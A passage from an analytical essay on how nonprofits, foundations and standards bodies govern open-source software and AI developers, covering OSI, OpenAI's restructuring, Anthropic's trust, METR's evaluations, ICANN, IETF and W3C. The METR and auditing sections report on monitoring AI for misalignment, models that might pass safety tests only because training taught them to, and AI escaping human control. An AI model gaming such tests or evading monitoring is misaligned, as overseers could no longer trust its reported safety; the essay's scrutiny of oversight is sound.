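The definition still excludes many models that those companies and their rivals would like to call open. Meta publicly rejected it, and the OSI's review found that Meta's Llama 2 and Microsoft's Phi-2 didn't qualify, while models from two non-profits, EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI, did. Phi-2's failure suggests that the definition wasn't written to please Microsoft. It doesn't rule out a milder influence shared by the whole industry, because requiring all the training data would have been harder on almost every large developer.

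The argument carried over into the OSI's 2025 board election. Individual supporters and affiliated organisations vote in these elections, but the board makes the appointments. Three critics ran on a shared reform platform. The OSI rejected one of them, Luke Faraone, for missing a deadline whose time zone it hadn't made clear. After voting closed, it asked the remaining candidates to sign an agreement requiring directors to support the board's decisions publicly. Bradley Kuhn and Richard Fontana returned it with changes, and the OSI left them out of the results.

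A board can reasonably expect its directors to accept its rules. But the OSI asked candidates to sign after the vote, so supporters had voted without knowing who would be eligible. Because the OSI didn't publish the two men's totals, nobody outside the organization could tell whether it had excluded a winner. The episode is evidence that the board could keep out its critics, but not that sponsors asked it to.

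The OSI's definition has no legal force. The EU's AI Act sets its own conditions for treating a model as open source, and they don't require developers to describe the data in as much detail as the OSI does. A developer whose model doesn't meet the OSI's definition can still call it open source and risk only some bad publicity.

### Accounts first, arguments later

In each dispute, the people who already had control could act at once, and everyone else had to find somebody to overrule them:

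| Dispute | Who could act at once | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems and Bundler | Administrators on GitHub | Ruby Central had no appeals process |
| WordPress | Mullenweg, through WordPress.org | A federal court |
| OSI election | The OSI's board | Voters had only an advisory role |

Emde told Brockmeier that after Shibata restored the RubyGems maintainers' access, any of them could have removed Haught. Ruby Central had asked them not to, and they didn't. Two days later, Haught used his account to remove them. The maintainers may have had the better claim to the code, but they had no quick way to enforce it.

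AI projects could have the same problem. The code for Agent Skills was still under Anthropic's GitHub account in October 2026, so if the AAIF and Anthropic had a dispute over the project, Anthropic could lock the foundation out before they settled who owned it. Moving the repository now would be much easier than recovering it during a dispute.

WP Engine got its access back within months because it could afford lawyers and show a court that it was losing business. An unpaid maintainer usually can't do either. An independent appeals panel would cost a foundation little, and it could help such maintainers if it had the power to restore their access while it heard the case. The panel would need its own administrator account so that it didn't have to rely on the people it had overruled to carry out its rulings.

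### The disputes nobody hears about

Counting cases like these wouldn't show how often funders capture foundations, because no dispute arises when a board quietly does what a funder wants, or when it quietly refuses and the funder drops the matter.

Suppose funders make 100 improper requests. Boards quietly agree to 80 and refuse 15. The other five become public fights, and the foundations win four of them. Anyone reading the news would conclude that foundations resist their funders 80 percent of the time, when they resisted only 19 of the 100 requests. If boards had quietly refused 80 requests and agreed to 15, the news would be the same, but foundations would have resisted 84.

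Public disputes are also more likely where the rules are poor. Ruby Central had no procedure for removing access, and the WordPress Foundation had no staff. A large foundation with careful lawyers might give in to its funders just as often without anyone outside noticing. Its maintainers might leave for better jobs rather than complain publicly.

Foundations could make the count possible by publishing their sponsorship agreements, board minutes and a list of requests from funders, including the ones they refuse. They could leave out personal details and unfixed security problems. Without such records, outsiders mostly learn about a funder's influence when someone with a grievance leaks it.

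## Non-profits with a say over AI models

Publishing every request from its funders would make a foundation easier to trust with code, but it would not give the foundation more control over the AI systems companies build with that code. A few non-profits have some say over those systems, but none gets it from an open-source licence.

### When a foundation objects to a product

If a company used MCP to connect an AI agent to its customers' bank accounts and let the agent move money without anyone's approval, the AAIF would have few ways to respond, even if every director thought this reckless.

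The foundation could expel the company, which would lose its committee seats but could keep using MCP. It could also refuse to certify the product or to let the company use MCP's logo. Losing certification would hurt the company if banks bought only certified agents. But trademark law generally lets a company state truthfully that its product works with MCP, and customers who have never heard of the certificate won't consider it when they buy.

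The foundation couldn't take the code away, and a stricter licence for future versions wouldn't affect the copy the company already has.

Changing the software itself is more promising. MCP's specification recommends that a person should always be able to stop an agent from using a tool, but its maintainers acknowledge in the same document that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A company can therefore ignore the advice and still have a working product.

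PyTorch's developers have had more success with a default setting. Opening a saved model used to be risky because the file could contain code that would run on the user's computer. In January 2025, they changed PyTorch to refuse most such code by default. This probably protected many people who never noticed the change. Such a default guards against carelessness, but it does little to stop a company that has decided to take the risk, because anyone can turn it off with a single setting.

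Some licences forbid harmful uses. In 2022, BigScience, an international research project, published a language model called BLOOM under a licence that bans specific uses, including medical advice. The licence doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, and enforcing it still requires someone to discover a violation and pay for a lawsuit. A foundation like the AAIF would also need the companies on its board to accept limits on their own products.

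### Who owns the computers

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Open (For Business)* (2023; a later version appeared in *Nature*) that building a large AI model takes computing power, data and a great deal of human labour as well as software. A few companies own most of the computing power and much of the data, so anyone who wants to do something ambitious with free software has to go to them for the rest.

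Free software can strengthen large technology companies. Widder, West and Whittaker pointed out that PyTorch and TensorFlow helped Meta and Google by training a generation of engineers on the companies' tools and encouraging outsiders to build things that fitted easily into their systems. They agreed that openness can make AI easier to inspect, reuse and extend, but denied that openness alone would spread power more widely.

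The history of community-built models mostly supports those who doubt that non-profits can govern AI independently. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 1,000 people from 66 countries worked on BLOOM. The project had no shortage of expertise, but Hugging Face, a company, coordinated the work, and the French government subsidised its access to a supercomputer.

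EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds models, has had the same problem on a smaller budget. It began in 2020 as an online group trying to reproduce GPT-3, which OpenAI had kept closed. Its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in 2022 with 20 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Even for this smaller model, EleutherAI relied on a cloud company, CoreWeave, for the chips.

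EleutherAI has since been more useful as a research group than as a competitor to OpenAI. Its Pythia project trained 16 models on public data in the same order and saved 154 versions of each during training so researchers could study how a model learns. EleutherAI also maintains a widely used program for testing language models.

A non-profit that trains a model has complete control over it until publication. In 2025 EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute removed material about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model kept its general abilities, and teaching it the missing material afterwards was much harder than usual. This contributes to safety, but EleutherAI can't make larger developers do the same.

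The best reply to Widder, West and Whittaker is that open software and models make it easier to leave a powerful company. A hospital that has downloaded a model's weights can rent computers from another supplier, and the developer can't withdraw the model or raise its price. PyTorch's move to a foundation seems to have encouraged chipmakers other than Nvidia to invest, which should eventually give buyers more choice. Open models can also pressure companies that prefer to keep theirs closed. Linåker and colleagues note that OpenAI released two models under the Apache licence in August 2025, after DeepSeek and Alibaba had published very capable ones.

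These are good reasons to want open AI, but they concern competition rather than oversight. Competition can force a company to cut its prices without making it more careful. Once thousands of people have copied a model's weights, nobody can recall them, not even the non-profit or company that published them. Spreading computing power more widely would let more people build AI systems, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to stop a dangerous one.

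### Five days in November

OpenAI's non-profit has had as clear a legal claim to control a leading AI developer as any non-profit. OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit research group, promising to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take outside investment, with investors' returns capped at 100 times what they put in. The non-profit's board still controlled the whole organization and had no obligation to make money for those investors.

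On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2025), in *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*, cite reports that some directors were worried about how fast he was turning research into products. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI's next board, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about safety. The dispute may therefore not have been a simple contest between safety and profit, but it did test whether the board could enforce an unpopular decision.

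OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive but could not keep him out. Microsoft, which was entitled to as much as 75 percent of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him. Many were loyal to Altman and also had a financial interest in his return, because the dismissal endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

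The directors had the legal right to hold out. *The New York Times* reported at the time that one of them, Helen Toner, had told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. A non-profit doesn't really control its company if it will never risk losing it, though Toner's statement sounded mad to many people in Silicon Valley.

However, holding out might not have made AI any safer. The board controlled the company, but most of the staff could have continued their work at Microsoft, which could have given them computers and where the non-profit would have had no authority. Linkerd's users faced a much smaller version of this problem when they had the code but not Buoyant's engineers.

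### What the attorneys general saved

The failed dismissal led OpenAI to rethink its structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Investors also wanted change. A funding deal in October 2024 valued OpenAI at $157 billion, and Feldman and colleagues cite a report that the investment would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured within two years.

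OpenAI's first plan would have ended the non-profit's control over the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan and agreed to keep the non-profit in charge. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), it did so after "engagement and prompting" from the two officials. They have an interest in taking the credit, but their account is plausible because they had the power to sue and OpenAI's investors wanted the matter settled.

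Two elected officials protected the non-profit's control after OpenAI had proposed to give it up. They had standing because OpenAI is a charity. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, and OpenAI's stated beneficiaries are "all of humanity". Oregon's attorney general has no comparable right to sue on behalf of the Linux Foundation.

The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not go to court to oppose it. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent in the company, then worth roughly $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the company's value grew enough. Microsoft had about 27 percent.

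The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI through a special class of shares that carries the right to appoint the company's directors. Its 26 percent stake would not normally be enough to win a shareholder vote. The foundation would keep the right to appoint directors even if new investors reduced its stake to 5 percent. California Attorney General (2025) set out the details in a signed agreement with OpenAI, and Delaware obtained similar commitments.

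| Power | What OpenAI agreed to | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing directors | Only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them | Most of the foundation's directors can sit on the company's board themselves |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | Somebody has to decide which questions count as safety |
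| Stopping a release | The foundation's safety committee can halt a model, even if it meets the company's own risk limits | The committee needs the company's staff to tell it about problems |
| Keeping control | California gets 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to weaken its rights | The state would still have to persuade a court to stop it |

The committee can halt a release without proving that OpenAI broke a rule. The AAIF's rules grant no comparable power. The committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings and must receive whatever safety information the company's directors receive. The first chair under the new structure, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could not sit on the company's board.

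The main reason for doubt is the overlap between the foundation's board and the company's. OpenAI had until 28 October 2026 to ensure that at least one more director served only on the foundation's board, for a total of at least two. If the foundation has eight directors, the other six can serve on both boards and outvote those two. Directors who know the company well will probably notice problems sooner, but they are a weak check on it if they have to overrule a decision they have just made as members of its board.

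OpenAI also promised annual training to remind these directors that their duty is to the mission. The company's own chief compliance officer helps provide it.

The foundation also has a financial conflict of interest. If halting a model reduced OpenAI's value by 10 percent, a $130 billion stake would lose $13 billion, which the foundation could otherwise have spent on medical research or other good causes. A director could sincerely conclude that releasing the model would serve the mission better. Selling some of the shares and investing the money elsewhere would reduce this conflict, but the foundation would gain less if OpenAI did well.

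Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman is arguably an exception, though a discouraging one. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, was a little more positive in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, calling the mission-only rule for safety decisions and the committee's power to halt a model "silver linings". These powers seem worth having, but their value depends on whether directors will use them when billions of dollars are at stake.

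California's agreement has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent. Its terms still apply in December 2026 unless the two sides have agreed to change them. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. That is encouraging, but OpenAI's slowdown would be evidence of non-profit control only if the foundation or its committee had insisted on it against management's wishes.

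### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has no non-profit parent. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees would elect a growing number of the company's directors and eventually a majority.

The trustees therefore have less to lose than the OpenAI Foundation if Anthropic delays a profitable model. But their main power is to choose directors, not to halt a release themselves. The 2023 design also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This could be a sensible precaution against trustees who behave badly, but it makes the trust's powers depend on the people with the most money at stake.

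That matters more now that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in October that the company had filed for a stock market listing. He credits it for its unusual governance and for accepting real costs, including contributing 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, but still considers its safety culture inadequate. The trust has not yet publicly faced a crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023.

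### Grades from an industry consortium

Some non-profits try to influence AI companies by measuring their products. MLCommons, a consortium whose members include Google, Intel, Meta and Nvidia, is best known for MLPerf, a set of tests that measure how quickly computers train and run AI models. Companies submit their own results, which their competitors review before publication. MLCommons owns the MLPerf name, so it can object if a company advertises a result that broke the rules.

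Rivalry keeps MLCommons, an industry body, honest about chip speed. If Nvidia exaggerates, Intel has an incentive to point it out, and customers spending millions of dollars on chips want to know.

In December 2024 MLCommons published AILuminate, which uses about 24,000 prompts to test whether chatbots give harmful answers on 12 kinds of hazard. It keeps half the prompts secret so that developers can't train their models to pass. In the first results, models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft scored "very good", while one from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI scored "poor". The low grade shows that non-profit status doesn't make a model safe, but it isn't evidence that non-profits are careless, because the institute had built that model for research. The results also show that a consortium with many large companies as members can publish ratings that reflect well on those companies.

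Most of AILuminate's grades compare a chatbot with a reference system made from other available models. A chatbot graded "good" is about as safe as the reference, which may not be safe enough. The test covers only what a chatbot writes in response to a prompt, not what an agent might do over several days with access to a company's servers. MLCommons can't delay the release of a model with a bad grade, though a bank could refuse to buy it.

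### METR goes inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, has had much closer access. Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks from its models and has asked METR to review parts of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. The company reasoned that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that tests and experience suggest they don't have seriously harmful goals, and that monitoring would probably catch many of the remaining problems.

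METR's review of this argument came out on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. It suggested some changes, and METR made minor ones without altering its conclusions.

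METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic had trained them well or could reliably stop them. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the same methods would detect a higher risk. METR's reason is much less reassuring than Anthropic's because models are improving quickly.

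Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the best argument for outside evaluators, because even an expert could not have discovered the problem from the public version alone.

METR's access has varied between reviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts, sent Anthropic written questions and interviewed staff. For the October review a year later, it had only one document.

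Five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced a much deeper arrangement, promising a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reported that six METR researchers would get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up the right to block publication but could still remove some information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR could tell readers whether it thought a redaction was justified.

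The first results appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

This finding is awkward for Anthropic, which evidently didn't prevent METR from publishing it. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

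Anthropic's reason is fair, because publishing a faster way to build AI could be dangerous. But Anthropic could also use that reason to hide something embarrassing, and readers couldn't tell the difference. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than the narrow categories it had described in October. METR's better access has made its opinion better informed, but the public has to take much of that opinion on trust.

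### Whether METR deserves that trust

METR relies on donations, and it addressed its June progress report to its funders (METR, 2026). In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which raises money from philanthropists. Its policy is not to accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free use of their models. This makes METR more independent of Anthropic than an accountant is of a paying client.

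Social ties, as well as money, can compromise an evaluator's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that accounting rules would disqualify an auditor with comparable ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about dangerous AI.

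These two criticisms are partly in tension. One is that METR's staff are too friendly with Anthropic's to criticise the company, and the other can imply that they are too worried about AI to judge it fairly. Both could be true of different people, but METR's record counts against the first. METR (2026) had already concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

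Gyges's other main objection is harder to answer. Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. If METR decided that a model was too dangerous to use, it could publish its opinion and perhaps persuade some employees, customers or politicians. It could not stop Anthropic from using the model, or force the company to hand over documents or let METR return the following year.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials work inside the largest banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisors after a critical report. In September Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The bad publicity from breaking such a pledge may be enough to deter a company while public attention is high.

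### Audits that companies can't cancel

Illinois will impose a firmer requirement on large AI developers, which must undergo independent audits every year from 2028 under a state law signed in July. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the law as the first to require such audits. A developer that dislikes one auditor's findings will still need an audit the next year.

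This would address one of METR's biggest weaknesses, but companies that choose and pay their own auditors can look for lenient ones, which is a known problem in accounting. An audit also doesn't give the auditor power to halt a model. A company might pass by showing that it followed its own safety policy, even if the policy was poor.

The EU's AI Act gives public officials more direct power. The European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and require the developer to restrict or recall it. If the Commission asked a non-profit such as METR for help, the non-profit's findings could therefore lead to a restriction or recall, although the Commission would make the final decision.

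Legal powers depend on politicians continuing to support them. Anthropic, which has given METR access, also circulated a draft federal bill in 2026 that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because so much state law would be lost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admitted that the company could have handled the draft better.

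Even a well-protected auditor needs to know what to measure. Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there is no settled way to test whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety test because it is safe or because training has taught it to do well on such tests. An Illinois auditor in 2028 will have a legal right to an answer, but may have no better way than METR has now to tell these two cases apart.

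## How other shared infrastructure is governed

METR can examine Anthropic's models only while the company allows it or a law requires it. Some non-profits that help run the internet are in a stronger position, because companies can't easily do without what they control. ICANN coordinates domain names such as wikipedia.org. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the standards that computers use to exchange data, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for browsers and web pages. Let's Encrypt, a free service run by a charity, issues the certificates that browsers need to make secure connections. Gaia-X, a European association, writes rules for cloud services.

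| Body | What others can't easily bypass | Who votes | Who pays | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN | The central list of domain endings | A board that community groups and a nominating committee mostly choose | Companies that sell domain names | Community groups, courts, California's attorney general |
| IETF | Nothing, though replacing its older standards would be very hard | Nobody, formally | Mainly the Internet Society, from .org fees | Internal appeals; companies that ignore a standard |
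| W3C | Nothing | Member organisations, with one vote each | Members | Its members; browser makers in practice |
| Let's Encrypt | Little, because rivals issue equivalent certificates | Its parent charity's board | Donors and sponsors | Browser makers |
| Gaia-X | Nothing | Members, but only European companies can hold board seats | Mainly members | Customers and governments that ignore its labels |

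### ICANN and the sale of .org

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a Californian charity that began work in 1998. It maintains the root zone, a list of who runs each domain ending. Verisign runs .com, for example, and the Public Interest Registry (PIR) runs .org. Anyone can publish a rival list, and a few people do. But an address on a rival list works only for people who have switched to that list, which makes it useless to a bank or a hospital, so almost everyone uses ICANN's.

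Until 2016 ICANN managed the top level of the internet's domain name system under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which could have given the work to another organisation. In 2005 a Commerce official asked ICANN to delay its decision on .xxx, a domain for pornography, and ICANN didn't approve it until 2011. Other governments disliked one country having this much influence.

When the contract ended, new bylaws gave five groups the power to overrule ICANN's board. They represent domain companies and others with an interest in endings such as .com, national registries, the bodies that hand out internet addresses, governments, and individual users. If four of the five agree, they can reject the budget or dismiss the entire board, and they can go to court in California to enforce their decision. To prevent a budget veto from taking the internet down, ICANN's *IANA FY26 Operating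 Plan and Budget* (2025) keeps the technical work of maintaining the list in a separate budget, with a caretaker version to fall back on.

The best test of ICANN's independence was the proposed sale of PIR, which ran more than 10.5 million domain names, many of them for charities. PIR belongs to the Internet Society, a charity that promotes internet standards and access. In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell it for $1.13 billion to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. Under the deal, PIR would become a for-profit company with $360 million of debt. Charities that used these domains feared higher prices and weaker protection for free speech.

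PIR's contract required ICANN's written consent to any change of control, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold. ICANN's board refused consent on 30 April 2020, objecting in its *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) that the debt would benefit the Internet Society, Ethos and other investors rather than the people who used .org. In 2018 PIR had passed about $48 million of its nearly $95 million in revenue to the Internet Society. If PIR had paid that much towards the debt each year, it would have needed seven and a half years to repay it, even without interest.

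Ethos had offered concessions. PIR would limit price rises until June 2027 and create a Stewardship Council that could veto changes to PIR's policies on censorship and personal data. But PIR's own board would have to approve the council's members, so ICANN doubted that the council would be independent. ICANN also didn't want to enforce PIR's promises.

California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, could intervene because ICANN is a charity in his state. His office subpoenaed it in January. In April he wrote that ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval", and promised to take whatever action was necessary to protect non-profits. According to CircleID's *The .ORG Acquisition Delayed Following California’s Attorney General Letter to ICANN* (2020), his letter arrived hours before the board was due to decide, and the board postponed its decision.

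We can't know how the directors would have voted without the letter. ICANN described the letter as one factor, not a decisive one, and the board had other good reasons to refuse. But if the board had approved the sale, it would probably have had to defend itself in court. Becerra had no direct authority over PIR, a Pennsylvania corporation, but ICANN's contract gave him a way to stop the sale.

ICANN also lost very little by refusing the sale. Most of its money comes from fees on domain names, and a .org name brings in the same fee whoever owns the registry. The Internet Society and Ethos both objected, but neither could punish ICANN by withholding money. CircleID's *ICANN Board Rejects the Proposed Sale of .ORG to Ethos Capital* (2020) reported that the Internet Society's chief executive complained that ICANN had overstepped its role. Murphy's *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13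 billion .org buyout* (2020) reported that Ethos called the decision a "dangerous precedent" for the industry.

The refusal hurt only one seller and one buyer, though, not the domain industry. ICANN had been much more accommodating in June 2019, when it removed the limits on .org prices even though nearly all of the more than 3,000 people and organisations that commented on the plan objected. The change made .org far more attractive to a private buyer. An independent panel later found that ICANN had broken its own rules on transparency, but the limits didn't return. In 2020 ICANN also let Verisign, its largest source of fees, raise the price of .com names, after the US government agreed to the increases. Stopping one company doesn't show that ICANN can resist the companies that collect its fees.

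### Engineers without votes

The Internet Society had a reasonable case for selling. The sale would have given it an endowment of about $1 billion, which at a 5 percent return would produce $50 million a year. PIR already paid it roughly that much, but income from the endowment would not have depended on a single domain. Some of the Internet Society's money supports the IETF, whose standards include the basic rules for sending data across the internet.

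The IETF has no members and charges no dues. Anyone can join its mailing lists and take part in the discussion. The chair of each working group decides, without counting votes, whether the group has reached "rough consensus", which means that it has dealt properly with serious objections even if some people remain unhappy. At meetings, people sometimes hum so the chair can hear roughly how much support a proposal has. *HTTP Cookies* describes a custom that participants speak for themselves rather than for their employers.

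The IETF budgeted for $13.6 million in revenue in 2025 (IETF Administration LLC, *Statement of Activity*, 2025). The Internet Society was to provide 61 percent of that, with $7.3 million in cash and $1 million for an endowment. Meeting fees were to bring in $2.5 million and sponsors $1.6 million. The IETF therefore depends far more on its largest funder than Apache did in the year of Anthropic's gift.

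But the Internet Society has little reason to favor any company's design, because it doesn't sell routers or phones and its money comes from the owners of millions of .org names, most of whom have no opinion about internet protocols. IETF (2024) announced that the Internet Society would provide $47.1 million between 2024 and March 2029, but Kühne (2026), in *IETF LLC Report to ISOC Board*, listed among the IETF's risks the possibility that the Internet Society might become unable to pay.

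This money pays for meetings and publishing, while employers pay most of the engineers. IETF (2025) reports that 53 percent of participants came from businesses and 9 percent from civil society. *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations* (Baron and Kanevskaia, 2021) tests whether working for a powerful company helps people become chairs. It compares the IETF with 3GPP, a mobile phone standards body whose participants openly represent companies.

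Between 2014 and 2017, Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm employed 15 percent of the IETF's attendees but 32 percent of its chairs. Experience explains much of the gap. The average chair had written 12 of the IETF's published documents, compared with two for the average attendee, and had sent about five times as many emails to its mailing lists.

To separate the effect of experience from that of employer, Baron and Kanevskaia compared the person chosen in each of 585 appointments with the people who had attended IETF meetings in the preceding year. Among people with similar records, the odds of appointment were about twice as high for employees of the five companies as for employees of other large participating companies. The advantage over employees of smaller companies was less consistent and depended on which other factors the researchers took into account.

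At 3GPP, the five companies' advantage disappeared after similar adjustments. 3GPP's rules try to prevent a group's chair and vice-chair from coming from the same company, and Baron and Kanevskaia suggest that openly balancing companies may work better than asking people to set aside their employers' interests. This is plausible, but their data include only 110 appointments at 3GPP, too few to rule out a moderate advantage. Their research centre has also received money from Qualcomm and Intel.

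The finding raises a concern about MCP, which gives positions to individuals and doesn't limit how many can share an employer. The IETF limits this on the committee that chooses its senior leaders. It draws ten voting members at random from volunteers and accepts no more than two from the same employer, so a company can hold at most a fifth of the votes, however many of its staff volunteer.

Corporate influence at the IETF doesn't seem to be growing quickly. *Two decades of IETF affiliations* (Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues, 2025) traced 73,764 people and 6,940 organisations from 2001 to 2023. The number of organisations taking part was stable in recent years, the number of people fell, and participation remained about as concentrated as before.

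Companies can also ignore what the engineers decide. Third-party cookies are small files that let an advertiser follow someone from one website to another. The IETF quickly recognised that they threatened people's privacy, according to *The Role of Institutions in the Design of Communication Technologies*. In 1997 the IETF published a standard that required browsers to block them by default. The industry opposed this but didn't control the IETF's money. Netscape and Microsoft, which made nearly all the browsers people used, didn't comply, so the standard made almost no difference. In 2011 the IETF replaced it with one that left the choice to browser makers.

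### Copy protection at the W3C

Browser makers also dominate the W3C, where organisations pay to take part. Membership in 2026 costs $7,900 for an American non-profit and €59,500 for a large French company (W3C, *Membership Fees*). Both get one vote, but the W3C tries to work by consensus, so the number of people an organisation can send to meetings matters. *Who shapes Web standards?* (Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz, 2025) found that 20 of 397 organisations supplied half the representatives in the groups that write standards or advise on them. Google had 693 representatives across all the W3C's temporary groups, more than any other organisation.

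The W3C's hardest decision concerned Encrypted Media Extensions, a standard way for browsers to play copy-protected films. Netflix, Google and Microsoft wanted it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that belonged to the W3C, worried about laws that forbid breaking copy protection even for a harmless purpose. Under these laws, a researcher looking for security flaws in a browser or someone adding descriptions to films for blind viewers could face a lawsuit.

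EFF offered to drop its opposition if W3C members promised to use these laws only alongside some other legal claim, such as copyright infringement. Film companies could still have sued pirates. The W3C said that an overwhelming majority of participants had rejected this promise before work on the standard continued. EFF (2017) objected that the W3C had never put the question to its whole membership. Both may be right, because only some members had taken part in the discussion.

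Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web and the W3C's director at the time, approved the standard in July 2017. EFF and its allies forced a vote of the members by appealing, the first appeal against a Director's decision in the W3C's history. W3C (2017) reported 108 votes for the standard, 57 against and 20 abstentions. Fewer than half of the W3C's more than 400 members voted. EFF resigned, complaining that many members' representatives had privately admitted they thought the standard was a terrible idea.

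Rejecting the standard wouldn't have removed copy protection from the web, because the main browsers already supported it, so the vote doesn't prove that large companies had captured the W3C. The W3C argued that viewers were safer with protection built into the browser than with extra software from elsewhere. Its choice was whether to demand the promise EFF wanted in return for approving the standard. The companies had spent years seeking that approval, so they clearly valued it, though perhaps not enough to accept the promise.

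They also had an alternative. In 2004 Apple, Mozilla and Opera had disagreed with the W3C about the future of HTML, the language of web pages, and started their own group. By 2019 the W3C had agreed to let that group maintain HTML. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla now lead the group.

The W3C has since spread decision-making among more people. It became an independent charity, whose board of directors first met in 2022, and a council now rules on formal objections, which Berners-Lee used to decide. This should prevent one person from overriding members' concerns, but no change to the W3C's rules can make Google add a feature to Chrome.

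### A charity that browsers can switch off

EFF had more success with Let's Encrypt, which it helped found. A browser checks each website's certificate to make sure it has reached the real site and can encrypt the connection. Certificates used to cost money and take some effort to install. Since 2015, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a Californian charity, has provided free, automatic certificates through Let's Encrypt.

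According to *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025), Let's Encrypt, a charity-run service, serves more than 700 million websites. When it started, browsers loaded 39 percent of pages over an encrypted connection; the figure is now above 95 percent in many parts of the world. Aas doesn't credit Let's Encrypt with all of that increase.

Let's Encrypt runs a live service, unlike the IETF and W3C. Its usual certificates last 90 days, so if it refused to renew a website's certificate, visitors would start seeing warnings within three months. Its power is limited because the website's owner could switch to another issuer quite easily. Let's Encrypt helped create a common protocol for requesting certificates, and its competitors use it too. Google, for example, also issues free certificates this way.

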